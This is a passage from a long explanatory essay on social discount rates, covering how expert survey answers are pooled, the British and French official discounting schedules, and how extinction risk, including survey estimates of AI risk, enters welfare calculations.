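Whether pooling should produce such a steep fall depends on why the answers differ. One possibility is that everyone is forecasting the same thing, the average interest rate over the next century. In 100 years, people will be able to check the forecasts against the true figure. Until then, each independent forecast adds information, and the average of many forecasts is more reliable than any one of them.

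If survey respondents are stating how much they think future generations should count, no later observation will show who was right. Surveying another thousand people would measure the disagreement more accurately but wouldn't reduce it.

Freeman and Groom argue that Weitzman's method suits only the second case. If the answers are unbiased, independent forecasts with the same error variance σ², and there are n of them, the certainty-equivalent rate at horizon H is approximately

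R(H) = r̄ - σ²H/(2n),

where r̄ is the average forecast. The uncertainty that lowers the rate is the uncertainty about the average, σ²/n, which shrinks as more people answer. With Weitzman's 2,160 answers, the formula lowers the rate at 100 years by only 0.002 percentage points.

That result is too strong, because economists read the same journals and use the same data, so their errors are related. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of c, then n forecasts carry as much information as

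N = n / (1 + (n - 1)c)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.08, Weitzman's 2,160 economists are worth about 12 independent forecasters, and asking a million more would hardly help. The respondent who took 0.5 percent from Drupp's survey shows how such a correlation can arise.

Freeman and Groom use a more elaborate model of correlation, but 12 is also the lowest effective number they consider. Even with 12, the 400-year rate is 72 percent of the short-term rate. If the answers are ethical views and the planner averages their discount factors, the 400-year rate is 32 percent of the short-term rate. In that case, the rate falls from 4 percent to 2.4 percent at 100 years and 1.3 percent at 400 years.

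The choice between these readings has large practical effects. The social cost of carbon is $15.93 per tonne of carbon if the answers are read as values, but $5.35 if they are read as forecasts worth 12 independent opinions. The lower figure is close to the $5.71 that a constant 4 percent discount rate gives. For the first phase of High Speed 2, a British railway, the estimated benefits are £21 billion on the first reading and £13 billion on the second.

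Nobody can now find out whether Weitzman's respondents were giving forecasts or value judgements, and many of them probably mixed the two. In Drupp's survey, 80 percent thought that both ethics and expected financial returns should influence the discount rate, and on average they gave ethics 62 percent of the weight. But that survey asked about each part of the rate separately, which makes the parts easier to classify. In an earlier version of the paper, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2015) treat growth and interest rates as forecasts, because their true values will eventually be known. They treat ρ and γ as possible value judgements, because people may still disagree about them in a century.

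For a model of extinction, this means that disagreement about ρ does not shrink as more experts answer, provided they left extinction risk out of ρ. Fitting a gamma distribution to the mean and standard deviation of the answers in Drupp's survey, 1.10 and 1.47 percent, gives a forward utility rate that falls from 1.1 percent now to 0.55 percent after 50 years and 0.37 percent after 100. The fit is rough because so many people answered zero, but those answers also make a steep fall in the rate hard to avoid. Even if everyone else gave no weight to utility 100 years from now, the 38 percent who chose 0.1 percent or less would keep the average discount factor for that date above 0.34.

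### Combining people who disagree

Geoffrey Heal and Antony Millner offered a justification for averaging discount factors over ethical views in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy* (2014). They regard the utility discount rate as an ethical choice on which people can legitimately disagree, so they look for a fair and efficient compromise instead of a correct value.

Their planner maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with each person's future discounted at that person's own rate. The efficient plan gives impatient people more consumption early and patient people more later. If everyone has the same curvature, the group's utility discount rate at any date is

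ρ(t) = s₁(t)ρ₁ + s₂(t)ρ₂ + …,

where s₁(t) is the first person's share of total consumption at that date, and so on. The patient people's shares grow over time, so the group's rate falls towards the lowest rate in the group.

If two people have the utility discount rates that Stern and Nordhaus used, 0.1 and 1 percent, and start with equal shares of consumption, the group's rate begins at 0.55 percent. If the curvature of their utility functions is 1, the group's rate falls to 0.36 percent after a century, the same rate a planner would get by averaging their discount factors. If the curvature is 2, it falls only to 0.45 percent, because people then prefer smoother consumption and trade less of it across time.

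Freeman and Groom describe a similar defence of Weitzman's average, in which experts with logarithmic utility trade in an imaginary market. Each expert's weight is their wealth multiplied by their utility discount rate. For the weights to be equal, as in Weitzman's average, someone with a rate of 0.1 percent must start with ten times the wealth of someone with a rate of 1 percent. The model also cannot include a rate of exactly zero, the most common answer in Drupp's survey.

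People cannot settle a disagreement about extinction by trading. A patient person can save while an impatient one spends, but they share the same chance of human survival, so the planner has to choose a single future for everyone. If the planner adds up each person's evaluation of that future, with equal weights today, the result is again the average discount factor, whatever the curvature.

The compromise also depends on when the group makes it. If a new committee with the same two views met in a hundred years and gave both members equal weight, its rate would start again at 0.55 percent, not at the 0.36 percent the first committee had planned. The later committee would follow the original plan only if it agreed to keep the earlier weights.

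If experts voted on the rate instead, several plausible voting rules would select the median view, as Freeman and Groom note, citing Heal. Among Drupp's experts, the median is a utility discount rate of 0.5 percent, which would apply at every date. The gamma distribution fitted to the same answers gives a similar forward rate for the first century but only 0.1 percent after 500 years, so the method of combining opinions matters most for the distant future.

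Millner later gave a reason to expect planners to agree about the distant future without bargaining. As Freeman and Groom summarise the argument, planners start with different ethical theories, but each accepts some chance of changing their mind. They then all agree on the discount rate for the sufficiently distant future. If a zero utility rate is still a view they might come to hold, the part of that discount rate due to pure time preference approaches zero. The argument would not persuade someone who is certain that 1 percent is right, and it does not settle the rate for the next few decades.

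### Growth and AI risk

The discounting surveys also show how much economic growth the experts expected. In the 2014 survey, their median forecast for world growth in consumption per person was 1.6 percent a year. Only 28 of the 181 expected more than 2 percent, and none expected more than 5. Respondents to the 2026 British survey expected slower growth in their own country, with a median forecast of 1.35 percent a year for the next ten years and 1 percent for the next hundred, a rate at which consumption takes about 230 years to rise tenfold.

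Most of the surveyed experts were evidently not assuming that AI would transform the economy. Their recommended social discount rates reflect forecasts of slow growth, so anyone who expects such a transformation cannot simply adopt them. Their answers on ρ are easier to reuse, because how much a later person's wellbeing should count need not depend on how rich that person will be.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey dates from late 2023, so it records opinion before the rapid advances of the following three years. It still shows how much the wording of a question affects the answers.

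The researchers received different versions of the question about catastrophe. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. Another asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. That is a narrower event, so it cannot be more likely, but the median was higher, at 10 percent, as was the mean, at 19.4 percent. Mentioning a particular cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

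Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of automation, which matter for growth. The researchers collectively gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When they were asked about every occupation instead, the 50 percent date was 2116.

Estimates of AI risk also depend on which experts are asked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists in catastrophic risks and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting shorter-term events. The median specialist on AI gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. It is unclear which group to believe, because superforecasters have proved their skill only on questions that resolve within a few years, and specialists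 may have chosen their field because they were already worried.

These forecasts will be hard to check, even in hindsight, because both 0.38 percent and 3 percent will look reasonable if humanity survives, and nobody will be left to compare them if it doesn't. Pooling more opinions may therefore reduce the uncertainty much less than it would for interest rates.

A planner who pools the researchers' estimates must choose between the median and the mean. For a one-time risk, expected welfare depends on the average probability, so a planner who gives every researcher's opinion equal weight should use the mean. In the earlier example, where AI multiplies consumption by ten, the cutoff at a curvature of 2 was 13 percent. The planner would therefore go ahead using the researchers' median of 5 percent but not using their mean of 16.2 percent. That mean overstates the risk of extinction, however,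 because the survey question also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

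## How do the United Kingdom and France set long-term discount rates?

An official who appraises a railway needs one discount rate for each future year, so a government has to choose among the views in the surveys. British departments take their rates from HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the finance ministry's guide to weighing the costs and benefits of public projects. In 2003 it became the first national guide to use a falling rate, and many governments followed. The Treasury last revised the guide on 28 October 2026, after the review by Freeman and Groom, and cut the headline rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. France has changed its rate more often, and since 2013 its official formula has also depended on each project's risk.

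### The parts of the 3.5 percent

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance that applied from February until the October revision, adds three parts:

3.5% = 0.5% (pure time preference) + 1% (catastrophic risk, L) + 1 × 2% (curvature times growth).

This is the Ramsey formula with an extra term, L, which the Treasury defines as "an allowance for unpredictable risks that are not normally included in appraisal". It gives the example of disruption from a natural disaster unconnected with the project. L also includes a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with people's incomes.

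The Treasury used old values for the other inputs. Its 2 percent growth rate was the British average for 1949 to 1999, and it kept curvature at 1 although its own guidance cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. These choices partly offset each other, since a lower growth rate would have reduced the discount rate and a higher curvature would have raised it.

The Treasury used a separate rate of 1.5 percent for effects on health and life. It left out the 2 percent for growth because an extra year of life does not become less valuable to people as they grow richer. Freeman and Groom would drop the separate rate and instead convert health into money, let its monetary value rise with incomes, and discount it like everything else. If that value rises by 2 percent a year, discounting at 3.5 percent gives almost the same answer as the old health rate.

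### How much the falling schedule matters

Under the old guidance, the rate was 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent for years 76 to 125. These are forward rates, so each applies only to the years in its own band. Freeman and Groom recommend 3, 2.5 and 2.25 percent for the same bands, and 1.5, 1 and 0.75 percent for "social insurance" projects such as preparing for pandemics. The table gives the present value of £1 under each set of rates.

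| Years from now | Flat 3.5% | Old schedule | Old schedule without pure time preference | Recommended, standard projects | Recommended, social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35.6p | 35.6p | 41.2p | 41.2p | 64.0p |
| 75 | 7.6p | 9.4p | 13.1p | 13.6p | 40.9p |
| 100 | 3.2p | 5.1p | 7.7p | 7.8p | 33.9p |
| 125 | 1.4p | 2.7p | 4.6p | 4.5p | 28.1p |

By year 125, the old schedule gives benefits twice the weight that a flat rate would. For most projects, the declining rate has a much smaller effect on total value, because most of the value arrives early. A benefit of £1 every year for 125 years is worth £28.20 at a flat 3.5 percent and £29.80 on the old schedule, about 6 percent more. On the recommended schedule it is worth £34.70, largely because the rate is lower from the first year.

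The column without pure time preference comes from a test that the Treasury required for projects lasting more than 50 years. Officials had to repeat the calculation with pure time preference set to zero and explain the difference, because the Stern review had argued that impatience could not justify large, irreversible transfers of wealth from future people to present ones. Removing pure time preference raises the present value of a benefit a century away by half.

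Freeman and Groom want to abolish this test. They argue that a present value should express the government's single best view of social welfare, so there should be one rate for each date and level of risk. They would instead have projects that affect later generations report their benefits year by year without discounting, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately. Their own schedule happens to give almost the same long-run weights as the test, although it keeps pure time preference at 0.5 percent. But the results would no longer show the ethical disagreement about that 0.5 percent, and a minister would have to find it in a table of undiscounted figures.

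The Treasury says it lowers the rate over time because the future values of the formula's parts are uncertain. It did not estimate a separate path for each part, but shrank them all in proportion. Comparing its tables for the main rate, the health rate and the rate without pure time preference shows that after year 75, L, the allowance for catastrophic risk, has fallen from 1 percent to 0.71 percent. L fell because the Treasury scaled down the whole formula, not because it had forecast that catastrophes would become rarer.

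### From 2003 to the 2026 review

Before 2003 the British discount rate was 6 percent and reflected what money would have earned if the government had left it in the private sector. HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025) describes the 2003 switch to a rate based on how society values consumption at different dates. Under the 2003 schedule, the rate fell in steps to 1 percent for effects more than 300 years away.

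Freeman and Groom reviewed the parameters with Michael Spackman in 2018. The Treasury kept the 3.5 percent rate, but from that year it limited present-value calculations to 125 years. The limit hardly matters for a steady stream of benefits. If the old schedule had stayed at 2.5 percent forever, benefits after year 125 would have added less than 4 percent to the total present value.

A second review considered whether environmental benefits should have a lower discount rate because nature is becoming scarcer. In its *Environmental Discount Rate Review Conclusion* (2021), HM Treasury rejected the idea as imprecise and told officials to raise the price of environmental benefits over time instead. This can have as large an effect as a lower rate. At a constant 3 percent discount rate, a benefit worth £1 million today has a present value of £52,000 if it arrives in 100 years at the same price,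 or £231,000 if its price rises by 1.5 percent a year.

People who wanted more investment outside London then told the Treasury that its discount rate was unfair to "transformational" schemes, whose benefits arrive late. In December 2025 the Treasury asked Freeman and Groom to review the rate again, and they reported on 30 June 2026.

| Part of the rate | Old value | Freeman and Groom's value |
|---|---|---|
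| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Curvature × growth | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Rare economic disasters | None | -0.5% |
| Adjustment after comparing other evidence | None | +0.125% |
| L | 1% | 1%, with a new meaning |
| Headline rate | 3.5% | 3% |

The small upward adjustment brings the risk-free part to 2 percent. Freeman and Groom regard the Ramsey formula as a simplification that can mislead if taken too literally, so they compared its result with survey answers, foreign guidance and the return on inflation-protected British government bonds. Those bonds paid between 1.7 and 2.2 percent in June 2026, depending on their maturity.

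Ministers quickly adopted the headline figure. Parashuraman reported for Reuters on 4 September that the Treasury would cut the rate to 3 percent to give transport, housing and social projects a "fairer hearing". The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut in the October Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

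In Freeman and Groom's calculation, most of the cut comes from expecting slower growth and allowing for a chance of severe slumps. Ministers, however, presented the lower rate as help for ambitious investment. An official who expected a project to transform growth would have a reason to use a higher rate for its later benefits, because the people receiving them would be richer.

### Two meanings of catastrophe

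Freeman and Groom kept L at 1 percent but gave a new reason for it. They found that the old allowance mixed existential risk, the risk of individual death and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities", so it is impossible to tell how much of the 1 percent represented extinction risk. The Treasury described the figure as a probability, but no British government has claimed that humanity is more likely than not to die out within a century, as a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction would imply.

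The old guidance and the new review also treat disasters in opposite ways. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a disaster next year destroys a project and all its benefits. This lowers the project's expected benefit by 1 percent, which is a reason to discount it more. Now suppose the disaster leaves the project intact but halves everyone's consumption. With a curvature of 1.25, an extra pound is then worth about 2.4 times as much as usual, so a 1 percent chance of this disaster raises the expected value of the project's benefit by 1.4 percent, which is a reason to discount it less.

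The old L was based on the first kind of disaster. Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point from the discount rate for rare disasters of the second kind, because people who fear a deep slump want to save for it. Their recommended rate has no separate term for human extinction. They would account for obsolescence by lowering a project's forecast benefits, and they would leave individual deaths out of the rate.

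The rest of L is a premium for risk that a government cannot remove by spreading it among taxpayers. This risk remains because many projects return less than expected at once in a recession, when taxpayers are already poorer. An older argument, the Arrow-Lind theorem, held that governments could ignore project risk because they divide it among millions of taxpayers. That division makes the risk of a single bridge trivial for each taxpayer, but it doesn't reduce the risk of a recession.

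Freeman and Groom chose a premium of 1 percent as a compromise. Their welfare model could justify 0.5 percent, while evidence from financial markets suggested 1.9 percent for an average public project. Survey answers were close to 1 percent, and foreign guidance ranged from zero to 2 percent. The headline rate would have been 2.5 percent using the welfare model alone, or 3.9 percent using the market evidence alone.

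### Beta, and why insurance earns a lower rate

The premium should depend on a project's beta, which measures how strongly its benefits rise and fall with the economy. A beta of zero means the benefits do not depend on the economy, and a negative beta means they are largest when people are poor.

Suppose consumption is equally likely to turn out 10 percent above or 10 percent below its expected level. A railway would provide £110 of benefits in the good case and £90 in the bad one. A relief programme would provide £90 in the good case and £110 in the bad one. Both average £100. With a curvature of 1.25, an extra pound is worth about 0.89 times as much in the good case as it would be at the expected level of consumption, and about 1.14 times as much in the bad case. When the benefits are weighted by these values, the railway is worth as much as a guaranteed £98.75 and the relief programme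 as much as a guaranteed £101.25.

An appraiser can make this correction to the benefits themselves or to the discount rate. The usual formula for the rate is

r = risk-free rate + beta × risk premium.

A negative beta makes the second term negative, so a project that pays off in bad times has a discount rate below the risk-free rate. Such a project is like household insurance, which people buy even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they will claim.

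Ordinary economic fluctuations justify only a tiny premium. If consumption growth varies independently from year to year, the premium is roughly the curvature times the variance of growth. With a curvature of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the premium is 0.05 percent a year. Freeman and Groom get 0.3 to 0.5 percent by including rare disasters. Investors in shares demand far more, about 5 percent a year in Britain, and economists have never fully explained why. A government that sets an official premium has to decide how much to rely on this market evidence.

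Many of the experts whom Freeman and Groom consulted wanted a separate premium for every project. Freeman and Groom agreed in principle but recommended a single premium of 1 percent for nearly all projects, because good estimates of beta for British public services are scarce. They also understood that the use of betas has been "patchy at best" where other governments publish them, even in departments that would have gained from a lower rate.

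The exception is social insurance, which has a premium of -0.5 percent. A department could use this premium only with the Treasury's consent, for projects that protect society in its worst periods, such as defences against pandemics or the largest terrorist attacks. A benefit of £1 million in 50 years is worth £251,000 today at the standard rates and £524,000 at the social insurance rates.

### France

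French planners used a discount rate of 8 percent from 1985. In 2005, a commission under Daniel Lebègue proposed 4 percent for the first 30 years and 2 percent after that, in *Révision du taux d'actualisation des investissements publics*. The change raised the present value of €1 million in 100 years from about €450 to about €77,000. Under Britain's schedule at the time, the same benefit would have been worth only about €51,000. Britain's rate started lower, but the French rate fell further and faster.

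The Lebègue schedule applied to safe and risky projects alike. Christian Gollier criticised this and chaired a government commission on the subject, which published *Le calcul du risque dans les investissements publics* in 2011. He argued that a single rate leads the government to build too many projects that add to the economy's risks, because it overvalues them, and too few that reduce those risks, because it undervalues them.

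Émile Quinet's commission put beta into the official method in *L'évaluation socioéconomique des investissements publics* (2013). It set the risk-free rate at 2.5 percent until 2070 and 1.5 percent afterwards, and the premium for each unit of beta at 2 percent until 2070 and 3 percent afterwards. Whether the discount rate falls, rises or stays the same therefore depends on the project:

| Beta | Rate until 2070 | Rate after 2070 |
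|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| 0 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 7.5% |

Lasting uncertainty about growth raises the premium and lowers the risk-free rate at longer horizons. As Traeger pointed out, it makes a guaranteed benefit more valuable the further away it is. It also makes a benefit that depends on prosperity less valuable, because that benefit will be small when people are poor.

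For a project with a beta of 1, the two changes cancel, so the rate under Quinet was 4.5 percent at every date. Under Lebègue, it had been 2 percent after year 30. The present value of €1 million received in 100 years therefore fell from €77,000 to about €12,000 for such a project, but rose to €129,000 for a project with a beta of zero. France now applied a falling rate only to projects with a beta below 1.

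In 2021 France Stratégie, then the government's policy-planning agency, lowered the rate again. The new formula is 1.2 percent plus beta times 2 percent, with a default of 3.2 percent for projects whose beta nobody has estimated. The formula applies until 2070, and the agency left the rate for later years to future work.

The default matters a great deal if analysts rarely estimate beta. Gollier and his co-authors estimated American betas of 2.27 for rail and -0.32 for hospitals, which would give rates of 5.7 and 0.6 percent under the French formula. A benefit of €1 million in 40 years would then be worth about €107,000 today if it came from a railway and €800,000 if it came from a hospital. At the default rate both are worth €284,000, so Gollier's complaint about a single rate would still apply to any project that uses the default. French betas may well differ from American ones, and estimates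 for public services are uncertain everywhere, but the errors would have to be very large for the default to be right for both projects.

### Why each country lets the rate fall

The headline rates are now close, at 3 percent in Britain and 3.2 percent in France, but they are made up differently. Britain's consists of a 2 percent risk-free rate and a 1 percent risk premium, by Freeman and Groom's calculation, while France's consists of a 1.2 percent risk-free rate and a 2 percent risk premium. A project whose benefits are unrelated to the economy would therefore be valued much more highly under the French formula.

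The two countries also began with different reasons for a falling rate, but those reasons have since become more similar. The original British schedule came from models of American interest rates, the kind of evidence that Newell and Pizer used, while the French commissions reasoned from uncertainty about growth. Freeman and Groom have in effect moved Britain to the French argument, using data on British consumption from 1830 to 2025.

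Those data gave limited support for a falling rate. In the standard model, ordinary variation in British growth is too small and too short-lived to produce much decline. A substantial decline came only from allowing for "structural uncertainty", the possibility that the economy enters a different state, such as very slow growth, and stays there for a long time. Many survey respondents expected growth to slow permanently, and the historical record contains long periods of even slower growth. The resulting risk-free rate falls by 0.75 percentage points over a century and hardly at all afterwards. The old schedule fell by 1 point by year 76, and the 2003 version eventually fell by 2.5 points.

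They also kept the risk premium the same at all dates, which is the main remaining difference from Quinet's approach. With a flat premium, every project gets a falling discount rate, including a railway that would be busy only in a rich future. If the rate declines because of lasting uncertainty about growth, then for consistency the premium should probably rise too, at least for projects whose benefits depend strongly on the economy. A flat premium is easier to administer, but there is too little evidence on British betas to tell how much accuracy it loses.

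### Decisions outside the schedules

Freeman and Groom recommend against setting any discount rate beyond year 125, because small differences in assumptions matter too much at that distance. If the forward rate after year 125 were 1.25 percent instead of 2.25 percent, a benefit in year 300 would be worth over five times as much, and no one could determine from data which rate was right. They would replace the schedule with explicit welfare analysis for these later years. They would do the same for transformational projects at any date, partly because such projects may change the growth rate on which the schedule depends.

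Both countries' schedules share the Ramsey formula's limits, being suited only to evaluating modest additions to the consumption of people who will exist anyway. Lebègue, Quinet and the Treasury did not design them to judge a technology that might multiply incomes or kill everyone.

The social insurance rate exists for disasters, but the reason it is low does not apply to extinction. It is low because survivors of a disaster would be poor and would value each extra pound highly, and extinction leaves no survivors. A pandemic programme that also reduced the chance of extinction would get credit through this rate for helping people during a bad epidemic, but the lives of all later generations would have to be counted separately.

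The 125-year limit is harmless for a railway, but for extinction it would also exclude much of what is at stake. If population and wellbeing stayed constant forever and a planner discounted wellbeing at the Treasury's 0.5 percent rate for pure time preference, about 54 percent of the total value of the future would lie beyond year 125.

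## How does the risk of human extinction enter the discount rate?

As Mintz-Woo argued, a planner can discount later wellbeing for the chance of extinction without being impatient. If the extinction hazard is a constant h per year, the chance that anyone is alive in year t is e^(-ht), and the planner multiplies wellbeing in that year by this chance. If ρ now stands for impatience alone, expected total welfare is

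∫ e^(-ρt) × e^(-ht) × N_t × u(c_t) dt = ∫ e^(-(ρ + h)t) × N_t × u(c_t) dt,

where N_t and c_t are population and consumption if humanity survives. A constant hazard of h therefore has the same effect as adding h to the utility discount rate. A one-time risk instead lowers the weight on all later years by the same proportion.

In the classic example, the Stern Review on climate change discounted future wellbeing by 0.1 percent a year to allow for the risk of human extinction. At that rate, wellbeing keeps 90 percent of its weight after a century, 61 percent after 500 years and 37 percent after 1,000. If the annual risk of extinction is a constant h, humanity would last another 1/h years on average, which is 1,000 years at Stern's rate.

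Natural disasters cannot account for a hazard that high. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. That estimate is based on the record of large natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species have lasted. Stern's figure is at least 870 times higher, so anyone who accepts both must think that people create nearly all of the danger. People can also change the dangers they create, which complicates the simple formula.

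### When nobody knows the hazard

Suppose the risk of extinction is constant and equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 percent a year. The chance of surviving to any date is then the average of the chances in the two cases.

| Years from now | Chance of survival | Chance at the mean hazard, 0.55% | Forward hazard | Probability that the hazard is 0.1%, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.55% | 50% |
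| 100 | 64% | 58% | 0.36% | 71% |
| 200 | 48% | 33% | 0.23% | 86% |
| 500 | 31% | 6% | 0.11% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.4% | 0.10% | Over 99.9% |

This calculation applies Weitzman's arithmetic to survival, but it avoids the dispute over whether to average present or future values. If you accept the odds, the average of the two survival chances is the overall chance of survival.

The forward hazard falls because survival is evidence that the hazard is low. Humanity has a 61 percent chance of lasting 500 years if the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, but only a 0.7 percent chance if it is 1 percent. People alive in 500 years could therefore be almost sure that the hazard had been low all along. Their estimate would be lower than ours because they had more evidence, even though the world had become no safer.

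This uncertainty matters less the more impatient the planner is. In this example, humanity lasts another 550 years on average, compared with 182 years if the hazard is fixed at its mean. A planner with a ρ of zero therefore values a future of constant wellbeing three times as highly when the uncertainty is included. With a ρ of 0.5 percent, including the uncertainty raises the value of that future from 95 to 117 years of present wellbeing, an increase of less than a quarter.

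A planner with a ρ of zero may get no finite value for survival if the possible hazards range down to zero. If the hazard follows a gamma distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both 0.55 percent, the chance of survival to year t is 1/(1 + 0.0055t), the hyperbolic curve from Tannira and Bettencourt. Humanity dies out eventually in every case, but the average length of its future is infinite because hazards very close to zero allow such long futures. The value of survival then depends on how much probability the planner gives to those tiny hazards, which the planner cannot settle with data.

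Humanity's survival since the invention of nuclear weapons is only weak evidence about the annual risk of extinction. The chance of surviving the past 80 years would be 92 percent if the annual risk were 0.1 percent, and 45 percent if it were 1 percent. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now about two to one in favor of the lower risk. Even this may overstate the evidence, since nobody would be alive to observe an extinction.

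### A dangerous period that might end

The hazard itself might also fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that civilisations that invent world-altering technology enter a "time of perils", and that some survive it by learning to control their inventions. Many people who think extinction risk is currently high hope humanity will do the same.

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much depends on that hope. In his simplest model, each century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same extinction risk, r. If humanity survives the present century, the expected value of what follows is v/r. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr. The action is therefore worth

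fr × v/r = fv.

Reducing extinction risk by a given proportion is worth the same whatever the initial level of risk. Halving it is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. But a cut of one percentage point is worth only a tenth as much when the risk is 20 percent as when it is 2 percent, because the people it saves can expect a shorter future. Thorstad concludes that high estimates of extinction risk, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's one in six for this century, weaken the argument that preventing extinction has astronomical value.

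Uncertainty about the level of a constant risk does not undermine Thorstad's argument. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv at every level of risk r, where v is the value of this century, so averaging over the possible levels gives fv again. Assuming that later centuries will be more valuable raises the value of the cut, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. If the Nth century from now is N² times as valuable as this one, Thorstad calculates that a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 times the value of this century when the risk is 20 percent per century, and about 50,000 times when it is 0.2 percent.

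A temporary danger changes the result more. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent. It uses Thorstad's model with constant value per century.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 |
| 5 centuries | 0.88 | 8.3 |
| 10 centuries | 0.36 | 2.8 |
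| 20 centuries | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| It never ends | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Prevention has a very high value only if the danger ends soon and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. Thorstad thinks there is little evidence for this. Old weapons remain after new ones arrive, and dangerous technology tends to become cheaper and easier to get. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he also criticises estimates that ignore background risk, the other dangers that remain after people prevent one catastrophe.

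People who expect the danger to pass can point to better detection of diseases, or to AI systems that enforce treaties and defend against other AI systems. They don't need to show that lasting safety is likely. If there is a 10 percent chance that risk falls to 0.1 percent after two centuries, and a 90 percent chance that it never falls, the same cut is worth about 1.7 centuries. That is 17 times its value if the danger were certain to be permanent. A sceptic has to argue that lasting safety is very improbable, which is harder than showing that it is unproven.

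Another reply, from economics, is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 argument that a growing society accepts more danger while it is poor and spends money to reduce it once it is rich. Extinction risk would then follow a Kuznets curve, rising and later falling as income grows, as some kinds of pollution have done. An online *Summary* of Thorstad's paper reports that he considers this the best argument that the danger is temporary. He objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the risk, when new technology is more plausible.

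### The Paradox of Doom

If extinction risk works like a discount rate, people who come to believe the risk is higher should care less about the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude in *The Paradox of Doom* that warnings about extinction may therefore weaken the incentive to prevent it.

A selfish person has no reason to distinguish extinction from ordinary death, since either one ends that person's consumption. If the yearly chance of individual death is 1 percent and the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1 percent, this person discounts the future at about 1.1 percent. A family that cares about its descendants can replace each death with a birth. If births keep its size constant, the family discounts the future at only 0.1 percent, even if the individual death rate doubles. Raising the yearly chance of extinction to 1 percent would raise the family's discount rate tenfold.

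Growiec and Prettner find the same result for a social planner in the long run. Births only partly offset deaths from a gene's standpoint, because a child carries half of each parent's genome. But nothing offsets extinction from any standpoint they consider.

They then argue that a higher perceived hazard makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in prevention, which may raise the hazard further. They suggest that this helps explain low spending on pandemic prevention and AI safety. They allow that people might still approve a measure if they believed it would reduce the hazard.

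That exception covers any preventive measure that people expect to work, so the paradox should be tested with a measure that lowers the hazard. With constant wellbeing, the future is worth 1/(ρ + h) years of present wellbeing. The table sets ρ at 0.5 percent and compares two permanent reductions in the hazard. The last column gives the largest share of wellbeing that people should be willing to give up every year to halve the hazard.

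| Yearly hazard | Value of the future | Gain from a cut of 0.05 points | Gain from halving the hazard | Largest yearly sacrifice worth making to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 167 years | 15 years | 15 years | 8% |
| 1% | 67 years | 2.3 years | 33 years | 33% |
| 5% | 18 years | 0.2 years | 15 years | 45% |

The paradox holds when the risk is cut by a fixed number of percentage points. It mostly fails when the risk is cut by a fixed proportion, because the gain is then larger at a hazard of 1 percent than at 0.1 percent, and the yearly sacrifice it justifies grows as the hazard rises. Real safety measures probably lie between the two, since a large risk may offer more easy improvements than a small one but still be harder to halve.

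Growiec and Prettner's argument is stronger for projects that do not affect extinction risk. A flood barrier that will protect people in a century has a 90 percent chance of being useful if the extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year, but only a 37 percent chance if it is 1 percent, so a society that expects to die out sooner has less reason to build one.

### Which hazards belong in the discount rate

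A planner can add the extinction hazard to the discount rate if the decision doesn't affect that hazard, as with the flood barrier. If the decision does affect it, as with the safety measure, the planner has to keep the hazard out of the rate and account for it in a separate survival term for each option.

Suppose impatience contributes 0.5 percent a year to the discount rate, unavoidable dangers add 0.1 percent, and AI adds a hazard of 1 percent that regulation would halve. Without regulation, a future of constant wellbeing is worth 1/(0.5% + 0.1% + 1%), or 62.5 years. With regulation, it is worth 1/(0.5% + 0.1% + 0.5%), or 90.9 years, a gain of 28.4 years.

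If an official used a single rate of 1.6 percent, covering all of today's dangers, for both options, the gain would disappear, because the official would be assuming that regulation had failed. If the official also multiplied by the chance of surviving AI, the two futures would be worth 38.5 and 47.6 years. The gain would be only 9.2 years, about a third of the true figure, because the calculation counts the AI hazard twice. A planner who adds an AI hazard to a utility rate from a survey, or to the old British rate, risks the same double counting, because those rates may already include some extinction risk.

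*The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh, separates extinction risk from the discount rate. Its welfare formula includes both a discount rate and a survival term that equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also calculate the chance of surviving human-made dangers separately, but their discount rate, ρ, covers unavoidable natural dangers as well as impatience.

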